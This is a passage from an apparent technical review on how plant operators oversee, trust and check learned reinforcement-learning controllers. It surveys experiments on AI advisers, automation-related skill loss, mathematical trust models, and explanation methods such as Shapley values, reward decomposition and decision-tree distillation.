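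Another training run showed how hard it can be to tell whether a takeover is working. A novice had raised the oxygen flow too quickly and an argon reading was climbing, so the novice handed control to the program. The reading kept climbing for some time before the program brought it back to normal, so anyone who judged the takeover by its first few minutes would have called it a mistake.

### An AI adviser in a simulated control room

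Advice from an AI system might save time on diagnosis. In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested this with 48 volunteers on a simulated formaldehyde plant. Most were students, many taking a master's in chemical engineering. All had on-screen procedures for dealing with alarms, and 25 also had an AI adviser.

Each volunteer faced three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control of a methanol tank failed. In the second, the tank lost its main nitrogen supply, and the volunteer had to slow the fall in pressure while a backup started. In the third, a temperature control failed, and the volunteer had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague in the field made repairs.

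The adviser combined two models. A probabilistic model, built mainly from the plant's physical equations, identified the fault, predicted the next ten minutes and recommended a range for each setting. A policy trained by reinforcement learning then chose an exact value, which the screen showed only if it lay within that range. For the first fault, the probabilistic model recommended a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic meters an hour, and the policy chose 5.6.

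Volunteers with the adviser responded faster to both tank faults, but not significantly faster to the reactor fault. They also reported less frustration, which Mietkiewicz and colleagues describe as a lower workload, although the overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups.

The adviser also seems to have reduced situation awareness, which means knowing the plant's present state, what it means and where it is heading. When volunteers rated their own awareness after each fault, the groups with and without the adviser did not differ significantly. But when the researchers interrupted them with questions during the fault, those with the adviser scored lower. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these volunteers relied too much on the adviser, while the others worked more slowly through the procedures and understood more. If so, the volunteers with the adviser did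 not notice that they understood less, which is a concern in itself.

Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) evidently analyze the same experiment in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, so their results add detail but not independent confirmation. Eye tracking showed that volunteers with the adviser looked mainly at its suggestions and less at the procedures. Their actions were closer to the prescribed ones and they had fewer alarms, but plant outcomes were nearly the same in both groups. During the reactor fault, when many alarms arrived together, the volunteers with the adviser became less accurate and had trouble following the recommended values. Advice may save time on diagnosis but still leave the operator too little time to carry it out.

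In their results, Abbas and colleagues report lower awareness among volunteers with the adviser, but in their abstract they report higher awareness. They also found that, among these volunteers, those who followed the adviser's values more closely did better on the questions asked during the faults. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that following advice reduces awareness, though more capable volunteers may have done both well. The correlation is also one of many from a small group, so it deserves little weight.

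A bigger limitation is that the experiment tested only good advice. An earlier version of the paper, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024), treats the policy's suggestions as "ideally optimal" for this experiment. The experiment can therefore show that novices respond faster to some faults with good advice, but not whether they would have caught bad advice or whether their lower awareness would have made them slower to do so.

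### Does more automation make failures worse?

Many researchers argue that a higher degree of automation improves results while the machine works but makes them worse when it fails. The degree of automation depends on how much of the job the machine does, from gathering information to choosing an action and carrying it out. A boiler controller that acts directly is more automated than one that only advises.

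The argument is that a higher degree of automation improves routine performance and lowers the operator's workload, but an operator who does less also knows less about the current state of the plant. When the automation fails, the operator therefore takes longer to understand the situation and recovers less well. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

The main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies, which Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarize in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but also with lower situation awareness and worse performance after failures. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues acknowledge that few of these studies observed real operators in complex workplaces.

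Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the effect in such a setting. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a nuclear power plant's entire control room. They were helped by a computerized procedure system with varying degrees of automation. Contrary to the prediction, the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation. The expected effects on workload and on performance after a failure did not appear.

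Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. Their most important objection is that a valve in the plant failed while the automation kept working. In the boiler, the equivalent would be a stuck feedwater valve rather than a controller that sets the feedwater flow too low. An operator with a good assistant may well cope better with the stuck valve, but that gives little evidence about what happens when the assistant is wrong.

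They also objected to the measure of situation awareness, which tested whether operators knew which measurements were important. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The experiment did not measure routine performance for comparison with performance after the failure, and it had only eight crews in each condition, which may be too few to detect a difference. Operators' own reports of being out of the loop, meaning out of touch with what the automation was doing, did fit the lumberjack effect.

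Jamieson and Skraaning's own slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, support some of these points. The slides report statistics for what is evidently the same experiment. The rise in awareness had a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for significance. The evidence that operators reported more difficulty under higher automation was statistically much stronger. Jamieson and Skraaning still held to their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and continued to warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex workplaces is lacking.

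Their case also rests on an earlier experiment, described in the slides, in which automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, awareness or performance after a failure. Most of the participants were engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone rather than in crews.

A third experiment, from 2009, came closer to direct control. Automation took a simulated nuclear plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers searched for moments when operators had lost track of what the plant was doing, and experts examined 17 probable cases. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the expected drop in performance did not occur. But automation was high throughout, so the experiment could not show whether operators would have done better with less automation.

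The two sides have mostly tested different things. The studies in the meta-analysis varied the degree of automation and, in many cases, let the automation itself fail, so they are better evidence about controller failures. But their simple tasks and inexperienced participants may exaggerate the effect. Jamieson and Skraaning's crews had training, colleagues and a realistic control room, which may all protect against it. Their results are a good reason not to assume that a skilled crew will lose track of the plant whenever automation increases, but they are much weaker evidence that the crew would notice a learned controller's wrong action in time.

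### Skills that fade

Automation also causes operators to lose skills they no longer use, but none of these experiments lasted long enough to show this. Bainbridge warned of it as well. An operator who has spent months watching a controller is out of practice at running the plant, yet will usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the job is hardest.

At the ENEOS Materials distillation column, the learned controller now makes the valve adjustments that operators once made roughly 32 times in an eight-hour shift, so a recently hired operator may have had little chance to practice them. Such skills also take a long time to build. In the shadow operator experiment, the two novices' scores improved over about 20 tests before leveling off.

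The operators' slow manual work during the Nanjing accident is consistent with a loss of skill, since the MPC program normally made these changes for them. It does not prove it, because they took over a plant that was already in trouble, and Yang and colleagues do not compare their performance with their work before the program was installed.

Even a modest loss of skill could remove most of the margin before the trip. If the attentive boiler operator needed 3 minutes instead of 2 to diagnose the problem, and 1 minute instead of half a minute to act, that margin would shrink from 2.5 minutes to 1. An operator with the same loss of skill who waited for the alarm would be 1.5 minutes too late.

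## How operators' trust follows a controller's reliability

An operator who has no time to judge every action must choose which ones to check, and the choice depends partly on how much they trust the controller. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as the attitude that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. Reliance is what the operator does, which may be to accept, check or override an action. Lee and See argue that trust guides reliance when people cannot fully understand a machine, as is usual with a learned controller.

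### A simulated pasteurization plant

The best-known evidence on how trust changes comes from simulated pasteurization plants of the 1990s. John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated plant that pasteurized orange juice. Participants could run each of its two pumps and its heater by hand or leave it to an automatic controller (*Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, 2021). They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one, according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023).

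Raeth and Reising (1998) report in _Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation_ that, during a fault, a pump delivered more or less than its setting, with an average error of 15, 20, 30 or 35%. Moray told them that the error also varied randomly around this average, so participants never saw a fixed discrepancy that they could correct for.

John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, found that participants' trust fell when a pump developed a fault, and that the effects of both brief and lasting faults spread over several trials. Trust was lowest soon after the fault began, then partly recovered even if the fault continued, probably because participants had learned to work around the faulty pump.

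In similar experiments, Muir and Moray found that people used automation they trusted and watched it less, and switched to manual control when they distrusted it. Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020) repeated this work with a newly programmed milk pasteurizer and 12 male students, and later with engineering students. Trust again grew with experience and recovered after faults, but the faults had relatively small effects on it. Muir and Moray had found that trust rested first on faith in the machine and only later on its dependability, but in the replication dependability was the best predictor throughout. The general pattern of loss and recovery therefore looks more reliable than any particular number from these experiments, none of which used working plant operators.

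### An equation for trust

Lee and Moray fitted an equation to their participants' ratings. With the coefficients that Raeth and Reising give, it reads

T(t) = 0.570 T(t−1) − 0.740 F(t) + (0.740 × 0.400) F(t−1) + 0.062 P(t) − (0.062 × 0.210) P(t−1)

T is trust on the scale from 1 to 10, and t is the trial number. P is the performance of the whole plant, including its operator, from 0 to 100. F is a code for fault size, with 0 for no fault, 1 for a 15% error, and up to 4 for a 35% error. The full model also has a random term, which the example below leaves out.

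Suppose performance has been steady at 80 with no faults. The equation then settles at a trust of 9.11. In the next trial, a pump develops a 30% error (F = 3) and performance drops to 60:

T = 0.570 × 9.11 − 0.740 × 3 + 0.062 × 60 − 0.013 × 80 = 5.65

What happens next depends on whether the fault continues. In the right-hand columns below, the fault continues, but the operator gradually learns to compensate for it and performance recovers.

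| Trial | Performance, brief fault | Trust, brief fault | Performance, lasting fault | Trust, lasting fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 80 | 9.1 | 80 | 9.1 |
| 1 | 60 | 5.7 | 60 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 80 | 8.3 | 60 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 80 | 8.6 | 70 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 80 | 8.8 | 80 | 5.6 |
| 5 | 80 | 9.0 | 80 | 5.8 |

After a brief fault, trust is nearly back to normal by the fifth trial. With a lasting fault, trust levels off at about 6.0, even though the plant performs as well as before. This matches the partial recovery in the experiments.

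The first term carries forward 57% of the trust lost in the previous trial, which would be too much on its own, so F(t−1) has a plus sign to offset part of that loss. With both terms, each step on the fault scale leaves trust 0.74 points lower in the same trial, about 0.13 lower in the next and 0.07 lower in the one after that. Lee and Moray found that adding older trials did not improve the fit.

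The equation covers only inexperienced participants and errors of 15 to 35%. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. Using it also requires a value for F, which plant records would seldom contain.

A further weakness is that the equation treats good and bad news alike: a fault of a given size lowers trust by as much as its removal later restores. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* cites several experiments in which failures moved trust much more than successes did. *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions* (2025) therefore proposes switching between several linear equations, so that trust can respond differently to good and bad performance. Guo and Yang took another route in a 2021 model, which predicted trust better than Lee and Moray's in a comparison that Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues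 describe. It keeps two running totals, α for successes and β for failures, and estimates trust as

T = α / (α + β)

People who react more strongly to failures than to successes are not necessarily overreacting, because a failure provides more information when a controller is usually right. Suppose appropriate and inappropriate actions count equally, and an operator has seen 98 appropriate actions and 2 inappropriate ones, so T is 0.98. One more appropriate action raises T by 0.0002, while one more inappropriate action lowers it by 0.0097, about 49 times as much.

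### Trust against self-confidence

An operator who distrusts a controller may still leave it on if they trust their own skill even less. In John Lee's second experiment, a model based on trust, self-confidence and each participant's bias accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in how much people used the three automatic controllers. A third experiment, with different faults, gave similar results. The biases matched participants' general attitudes to automation. Because the model requires each person's bias as an input, it would predict a newcomer's choices less well.

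Gao and Lee later put the idea in its simplest form, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues explain:

preference for automatic control = trust − self-confidence

Suppose two boiler operators both rate their trust in the controller at 8, then lower it to 5 after a badly timed cut in the firing rate. The first rates their own ability to run the boiler at 6, so their preference for the controller (trust minus self-confidence) drops from +2 to −1 and they take over. The second rates their own ability at 4, so their preference drops from +4 to +1 and they leave the controller on. Their trust ratings alone would not have been enough to predict which operator took over.

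The model also includes inertia. Each new preference is a weighted average of the old one and the latest evidence, where the evidence is the controller's apparent capability minus the operator's own. If the old preference has a weight of 0.75, an operator who starts at +2 and then keeps seeing evidence of −2 moves to 1.0, then 0.25, then −0.31. This operator takes over only after the third observation. If the observations come a minute apart, the delay could use up the 2.5 minutes that the attentive operator in the earlier boiler example had to spare.

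Gao and Lee tested their model on limited data, and the model assumes that operators can see how capable they and the controller are. In a plant that has run automatically for years, operators may have little recent evidence of their own capability. They may keep using a controller they no longer trust if their self-confidence fades along with their skills, or take over and do worse than the controller would have if it doesn't.

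### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See use three properties to describe how well trust fits a machine.

An operator's trust is well calibrated when it matches the machine's real capability. If 98% of the boiler controller's actions are appropriate, a well-calibrated operator expects about 98 in 100 to be appropriate. An operator who expects virtually every action to be appropriate trusts the controller too much, and one who expects only 80 in 100 trusts it too little.

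Resolution is how much an operator's trust changes when the controller's capability changes. Suppose a drifting oxygen sensor reduces the controller's share of appropriate actions from 98% to 80%. An operator whose expectation of that share drops only to 96% has poor resolution.

Specificity is how much an operator's trust depends on the particular function and moment. An operator with high functional specificity might trust the controller's feedwater settings more than its firing rates. One with high temporal specificity would trust it less for the ten minutes after a large steam user starts up.

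Without specificity, trust can be correct on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose that the controller's 20 inappropriate actions in 1,000 are distributed as follows:

| | Steady demand | Start-up of a large steam user | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Inappropriate actions | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Share appropriate | 99.5% | 70% | 98% |

An operator who always expects 98% of actions to be appropriate is perfectly calibrated overall, but slightly too suspicious during steady running and far too trusting during start-ups. If the operator has time to check 50 actions, a random selection will include one inappropriate action on average, while the 50 start-up actions will include 15. Knowing when to check can therefore help the operator catch more inappropriate actions without being any better at judging each one.

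Lee and See also distinguish three kinds of information that trust can be based on: what the machine has done, how it works, and what its designers built it for. The operator of a learned controller can learn its purpose from a manual but usually can't follow how it works, so trust depends heavily on its record. Lee and See warn that trust with a single basis tends to be fragile. Operators once had other evidence too. Lee and See quote a boiler operator, interviewed for a 1988 study by Shoshana Zuboff, who used to judge the boiler by its sounds and the color of the fire, and felt uncomfortable working away from them.

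### Why rare failures teach so little

Operators learn little about a controller's reliability from its record when failures are rare. Suppose the boiler suddenly loses a large part of its steam demand eight times a month, and the controller mishandles one such loss in ten. Four crews share the shifts, so each operator sees about two losses a month, or twelve in six months. The chance that the controller handles all twelve well is 0.9¹², or 28%, so more than a quarter of the operators would not have seen it mishandle one in that time.

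Even operators who see a failure may learn little from it. In Guo and Yang's model, a long record makes trust hard to change. Suppose the totals for successes and failures both start at 1, and a failure counts ten times as much as a success. After 10 successes, one failure lowers trust from 0.92 to 0.50. After 1,000 successes, which the boiler's controller could accumulate in little more than two shifts, one failure lowers it only from 0.999 to 0.989. That would be reasonable if the controller's errors were equally likely at any time, but a thousand good actions in steady running are almost no evidence of how it will handle a sudden loss of demand. Guo and Yang's model also assumes that the machine's ability stays constant, but changing the controller's learned model can alter that ability.

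Trust also affects how much evidence the operator collects. In John Lee's fourth experiment, participants monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it, in line with Muir and Moray's result. So an operator who trusts a controller looks at it less and has fewer chances to find a reason to doubt it. An operator who switches the controller off also loses evidence, because they no longer see how it would have acted.

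### How air traffic controllers learn about their tools

Operators can get around the limits of personal experience by pooling it. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, are studying how UK air traffic controllers pool theirs. They have observed work in two operations rooms and training sessions in simulators, and held discussions averaging about an hour with 12 controllers.

The air traffic controllers use software that predicts when aircraft may come too close together. One said that at least half of the potential conflicts a tool flagged "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another considered 90% of a tool's output "spot on" but had learned to be careful in certain situations after being "caught out here before". Procter and Rouncefield describe such knowledge as a map with contours of higher and lower trust. In Lee and See's terms, these controllers'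 trust has high specificity.

Air traffic controllers learn how far to trust a tool through practice and conversation. Members of a watch, the crew that shares a shift pattern, observe one another, swap tips and discuss why a colleague did something differently. Formal procedures also limit how much depends on any tool. Aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart whatever the software predicts, and before an aircraft passes from one sector to the next, the two sectors' controllers agree on its heading and height.

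The same could work in a plant. If the four boiler crews shared their experience, they could draw on 48 sudden losses of demand in six months instead of 12, and the chance of no failure among them would be below 1%. But somebody would have to recognize the failure and mention it. Talk can also spread false beliefs. Lee and See cite an experiment in which false alarms made people respond more slowly to warnings, but gossip that understated the number of false alarms counteracted the slowing.

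The study is good evidence of how skilled people come to trust a tool in some situations and not in others. It is weaker evidence that their trust is correct, because Procter and Rouncefield did not compare the air traffic controllers' beliefs with a record of the tools' errors. Air traffic controllers can also check an alert against the aircraft on their radar displays, while a boiler operator has no equally direct way to check whether a cut in the firing rate was too large.

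### Displaying the gap between trust and trustworthiness

A more technical approach is to measure people's trust as they work and warn them when it doesn't match the system's reliability. In *CRiDiT*, Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) built a tool to do this and tried it with 15 people, who used a chatbot for hiring, financial or legal tasks. The experiment is therefore not direct evidence about plants, but it shows a difficulty that any such display would face.

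At each of 144 steps, CRiDiT calculated two scores between 0 and 1. The machine score represented the chatbot's trustworthiness. The human score represented the participant's trust, and depended mostly on whether the participant accepted the chatbot's answer and partly on ratings. The screen showed both scores and the gap between them:

gap = human score − machine score

If the gap exceeded a threshold of 0.06 to 0.08 in either direction, the screen displayed either an instruction to verify the output carefully or a message that participants could rely on the system.

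A researcher secretly introduced flaws into some answers and lowered the machine score accordingly. The human score did not change in 16 of 25 cases. The warnings also had little effect. When participants trusted the chatbot too much by this measure and saw only a warning, their score stayed the same on 21 of 26 steps.

The gap between the two scores was also misleading. The machine score started at 0.925, the language model's result on a general knowledge test, while participants' trust scores started at 0.658 on average. CRiDiT therefore classed all 15 people as trusting the chatbot too little before they had used it. One participant in the legal task began with a gap of −0.267. When the researcher introduced a flaw, the machine score dropped to 0.730 and the gap shrank to −0.072. By this measure the participant was now better calibrated, even though the chatbot had become worse and the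 participant's trust had not fallen. At the next step, the participant's trust score rose to 0.876.

Ding and colleagues conclude that such a system should use the underlying evidence instead of the difference between two scores, since the difference doesn't show which score is wrong. For a boiler operator, a message that the controller has mishandled two of the last five start-ups would likewise be more useful than one that the operator's trust is 0.1 too high.

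### Trust or discrimination as the designer's target

Operators protect the plant by rejecting inappropriate control actions and accepting appropriate ones. Instead of aiming for the right level of trust, designers could aim directly for appropriate reliance, or for discrimination, the ability to tell appropriate actions from inappropriate ones, which d′ measures.

Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, as Lee and See stress. For example, an operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues report that the link between trust ratings and behavior varies widely in strength. People who are generally inclined to trust automation can even be better at detecting its failures. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for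 those who scored low. Procter and Rouncefield care most about whether people can tell a tool's dependable behavior from its undependable behavior, which is close to discrimination.

Trust matters because operators can tell good actions from bad only when they examine them. With 480 actions in a shift, they accept most without a close look, and the pasteurization experiments suggest that trust influences how often they look. Trust can also affect whether a controller stays in use. Zech, Hammes and colleagues (2026), who work on AI control of heating and lighting, write in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that an operator who doesn't trust a system will disable it, and that trust is hard to rebuild once lost. They base this on experience from two projects rather than on measurements, but it fits what participants did in the simulated plants.

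Reliance is also a difficult target, because operators can rely on a controller for different reasons. An operator who accepts every action during a start-up may trust the controller, doubt their own skill or be busy with alarms. Better training in manual control might help an operator who lacks confidence but would do little for one who is overloaded.

How well operators tell good control actions from bad ones is therefore a better final test than how much they trust the controller. Trust is more useful for explaining a poor result, but an overall rating is too coarse for that. On the boiler, designers would learn more by asking operators how much they trust each function in steady running and during start-ups, and comparing the answers with how often they check the controller under each condition.

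## How explanations of a learned action are made

Software can compute several kinds of explanation to help an operator check a control action. Two standards apply to all of them. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes how the policy produced the action, and useful if it helps the operator decide whether the action is appropriate. Researchers who develop these methods have mostly checked whether the explanations are faithful or look plausible. None of the studies below reports a test with plant operators.

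The methods are easiest to compare on a single action. Suppose the boiler has been making 500 kg of steam a minute and receiving the same amount of feedwater when steam demand jumps to 550 kg a minute. A little over a minute later, the drum level reads 20 mm high and the controller raises the feedwater by 8%, to 540 kg a minute. The increase is appropriate because only swelling makes the level read high. The boiler figures here and below are invented for illustration.

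### Feature attribution

Feature attribution assigns each of the controller's inputs a share of the action. Most studies of control use Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide what a group of players achieves together. These studies treat the inputs as the players and the action as the result to be divided.

The calculation needs the policy, the current inputs and a set of background data that represents ordinary running. For any set of inputs C, v(C) is the action the policy would take on average if it knew only the inputs in C and the others took background values. The Shapley value of input i is

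φ_i = Σ_C [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where n is the number of inputs and the sum covers every set C that leaves out input i. The second bracket is the change in the action when input i becomes known. The first is a weight, which makes the result an average over every order in which the inputs could become known.

Suppose the feedwater policy has only two inputs, steam flow and drum level.

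| Inputs known | Change in feedwater |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0% |
| Steam flow only | +11% |
| Drum level only | −2% |
| Both | +8% |

If the steam flow becomes known first, it adds 11 points and the level then subtracts 3. If the level becomes known first, it subtracts 2 points and the steam flow then adds 10. The steam flow's value is the average of 11 and 10, or +10.5, and the level's is −2.5. The two values add up to the 8% increase. From the two bars on the display, the operator can tell that the controller added water because of the steam flow and despite the high level.

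*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) sets out four conditions for dividing credit fairly among inputs. The contributions must add up to the total. Inputs that always make the same difference must receive equal credit, and an input that never makes a difference must receive none. If two models are combined in a weighted sum, the contributions must combine in the same way. Only Shapley values satisfy all four conditions. In a parliament where three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 of the 100 seats, for example, any two parties can pass a vote, so each party has a Shapley value of one third despite their unequal seats.

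The weak point is the step that treats an input as "unknown". A policy can't run without a steam flow, so the software has to supply one. If it draws a value from the background data without regard to the other inputs, it may combine the steam flow of a boiler at full load with the fuel flow of one that is idling. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) warns that a model's outputs for such inputs, which were absent from its training data, can make the attribution highly misleading. It cites a demonstration by Slack and colleagues, who built models that relied entirely on sensitive traits such as race. They altered only how the models responded to unrealistic inputs, and the resulting Shapley values attributed nothing to those traits.

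The software can instead draw only values that fit the known inputs. This avoids impossible combinations, but an input that the policy doesn't use may then receive credit because it is correlated with one the policy does use. The amount of computation is also a problem, since 20 inputs form more than a million sets. In practice engineers use approximations, most often a family of methods called SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations).

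Even exact Shapley values for an action don't show whether the action was a good one. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, shows that Shapley values applied to a policy explain what each input contributes to the decision, but not what it contributes to performance. On the boiler, +10.5 means that the steam flow raised the feedwater, not that raising it was good for the boiler. In their later paper, Beechey and colleagues propose a separate calculation for outcomes such as the reward collected, and argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning did not explain outcomes.

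### Sensitivity and perturbation

A cheaper method asks how much the action would change if one input changed slightly. For input j, the sensitivity is the size of the policy's slope at the current state:

g_j(s) = |∂π(s) / ∂s_j|

Here π(s) is the action itself, not a probability. On the boiler, one more kilogram of steam a minute might change the feedwater by 1 kg a minute, and one more millimeter of level might change it by 0.75 kg a minute. These two numbers are not comparable until the inputs are on a common scale, and taking the absolute value of the slope hides that a higher level reduces the feedwater. Sensitivity can also be zero when an input matters most. If a very high steam flow has already pushed the feedwater to the top of its range, a slightly different steam flow doesn't change it.

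Input perturbation uses larger changes. The engineer varies one input across a range, holds the others constant, and runs the policy at each point. With the level held at 20 mm high, the boiler's policy might cut the feedwater by 2% at a steam flow of 500 kg a minute, leave it unchanged at 510 and raise it by 8% at 550. The operator sees a curve and can check that it slopes the right way. The curve is faithful at the points tested because each one shows the policy's actual output, but it may be irrelevant if those points combine inputs in ways the plant never produces.

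### What three methods revealed about a compressed air controller

Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, applied perturbation, sensitivity and SHAP in turn to one learned controller, which sets the output of three 30-kilowatt compressors that supply air to a tool factory. Its inputs are the air pressure, a forecast of demand over the next 5 to 25 seconds and the current output of each compressor. The researchers trained it on a simulator fitted to about two weeks of factory data. On one representative day of recorded demand, the compressors used about 4% less energy than under the installed controller because the learned controller kept the pressure lower.

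1. For perturbation, they fixed the pressure at five values between 7.9 and 8.3 bar and swept the forecast demand from zero to more than the compressors could supply. At lower pressures, output rose with demand. With three compressors it rose in jumps, as the policy brought in another machine.
2. For sensitivity, they averaged the slopes over 800 randomly generated states. Pressure had by far the largest influence, followed by the first value of the demand forecast. The compressors' own outputs mattered little.
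3. For SHAP, they used 1,024 random background states and 120 test states. The ranking was mostly the same. For single decisions, low pressure pushed the output up and high pressure pushed it down, as an engineer would hope.

The methods disagreed in one arrangement, with three compressors and a three-step forecast. SHAP ranked the first compressor's output above the first forecast value, while sensitivity ranked it below. Both rankings can be correct, because SHAP measures a contribution relative to typical inputs and sensitivity measures a local slope. But an operator shown only one ranking would not know that the order depended on the method. The SHAP values also refer to the total output of all the compressors, so they can't explain why a particular machine started.

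The most informative result came from a policy that the researchers stopped training after only five rounds. SHAP ranked the first compressor's output as its most important input, above pressure. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. The ranking could also be a warning, because an engineer who expected pressure to come first would have had good reason to distrust this policy. But the expected ranking wouldn't show that a policy is sound, because SHAP could rank pressure first even if the policy responded to it twice as strongly as it should.

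The study gives engineers a sensible way to inspect a policy before they install it. It offers much less evidence about what an operator could do with a SHAP chart during a shift, because it did not test this and covered performance on only one day.

### Which goal favors the action

An operator may care less about the inputs than about what the controller is trying to achieve. Reward decomposition addresses this. Many learning algorithms estimate a Q-value, Q(s, a), which is the discounted total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. If the reward is a sum of parts, one for each goal c, so is the Q-value:

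Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

*Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) proves this from the fact that the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The proof requires every part to refer to the same policy. Engineers can obtain the parts by giving the algorithm a separate reward for each goal at every step while it still maximizes the total, as *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) describes.

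For each of the four parts of the boiler's reward, the operator could compare the controller's action with leaving the feedwater alone:

| Goal | Raise feedwater by 8% | Leave it alone | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | −41 | −40 | −1 |
| Pressure | −9 | −7 | −2 |
| Level | −6 | −14 | +8 |
| Little movement | −3 | −1 | −2 |
| Total | −59 | −62 | +3 |

The controller's action slightly increases fuel use, pressure error and movement to control the level better. With a dozen goals, such a table would be hard to read in a hurry. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a shorter form, the minimal sufficient explanation, which lists the smallest set of advantages that outweighs all the disadvantages. In this example, the only advantage it would list is better control of the level.

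*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) also shows when each part of the reward should arrive. On the boiler, the penalty for moving the setpoint comes in the first minute, and most of the benefit to the level comes after the swelling has gone. An operator who knew this would not expect the level to show immediately that the controller was right.

Decomposition most directly helps operators judge whether an action serves the site's current goals. An operator expecting a large steam user at three o'clock might see that the controller puts too little weight on pressure for that afternoon. But the table can contain only goals that someone wrote into the reward, and its numbers are the controller's estimates, which may be wrong. If the training simulator left out swelling, the −6 for level would accurately show what the controller estimated, but the estimate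 itself would be bad. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that reward-based explanations need further steps before people can act on them.

### Forecasting both actions

When operators disagree with a controller, they usually have another action in mind. A contrastive forecast simulates both actions from the current state and shows the results side by side. It needs a model of the plant, the current measurements and the operator's alternative.

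Here the operator might prefer to leave the feedwater alone, or to cut it by 8% because the level reads high. If each setting stayed in place, the simulated level in millimeters from normal might be:

| Minutes from now | Raise by 8% | Leave alone | Cut by 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +20 | +20 | +20 |
| 2 | +2 | −10 | −22 |
| 4 | −16 | −40 | −64 |
| 10 | −25 | −85 | −145 |

After ten minutes, the cut would have taken the level well past the alarm at −100 mm. The operator can see this without understanding the policy.

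The forecast doesn't describe how the policy chose its action. A policy that always raised the feedwater by 8%, whatever its inputs, would produce the same first column. So a forecast can be very useful even though it doesn't explain the choice, and an attribution that accurately describes how the policy chose can still be of little use.

However, a forecast depends heavily on the simulator, and the one in Darmstadt predicted savings that did not appear on the real network. A forecast also depends on the assumptions about later actions. The forecasts in the table hold each setting for ten minutes, but the real controller acts every minute and would soon correct a bad cut. If the simulation let the controller take over again after one minute, the three columns would be much more alike. A display should therefore state which assumption it uses.

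### Rules and trees fitted to the policy

Another approach replaces the policy with a simpler model that behaves almost the same, such as a decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in an action. Engineers record the policy's actions in many states and fit the tree to them. For the boiler, one path might be to raise the feedwater by 8% if steam flow exceeds feedwater by more than 40 kg a minute and the level is less than 60 mm high. Operators are used to rules of this kind.

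The main risk is that the tree differs from the policy when the choice matters. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) fitted a tree with 100 end points to a neural network that switches connections in a simulated power grid. They recorded the network's choices only when at least one line was above 85% of its limit. In test states, the tree chose the network's preferred action 78.3% of the time and one of its top three 99.9% of the time.

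The tree was also the better controller, keeping the grid running for the full three weeks in 59 of 100 simulated episodes, compared with 37 for the network. But the network relied mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, while the tree relied mainly on how the equipment was connected. An operator who read the tree to find out why the network had acted would often get the wrong reason, and in about a fifth of these states the wrong action too. A display could at least withhold the tree's rule whenever the tree and the network choose different actions.

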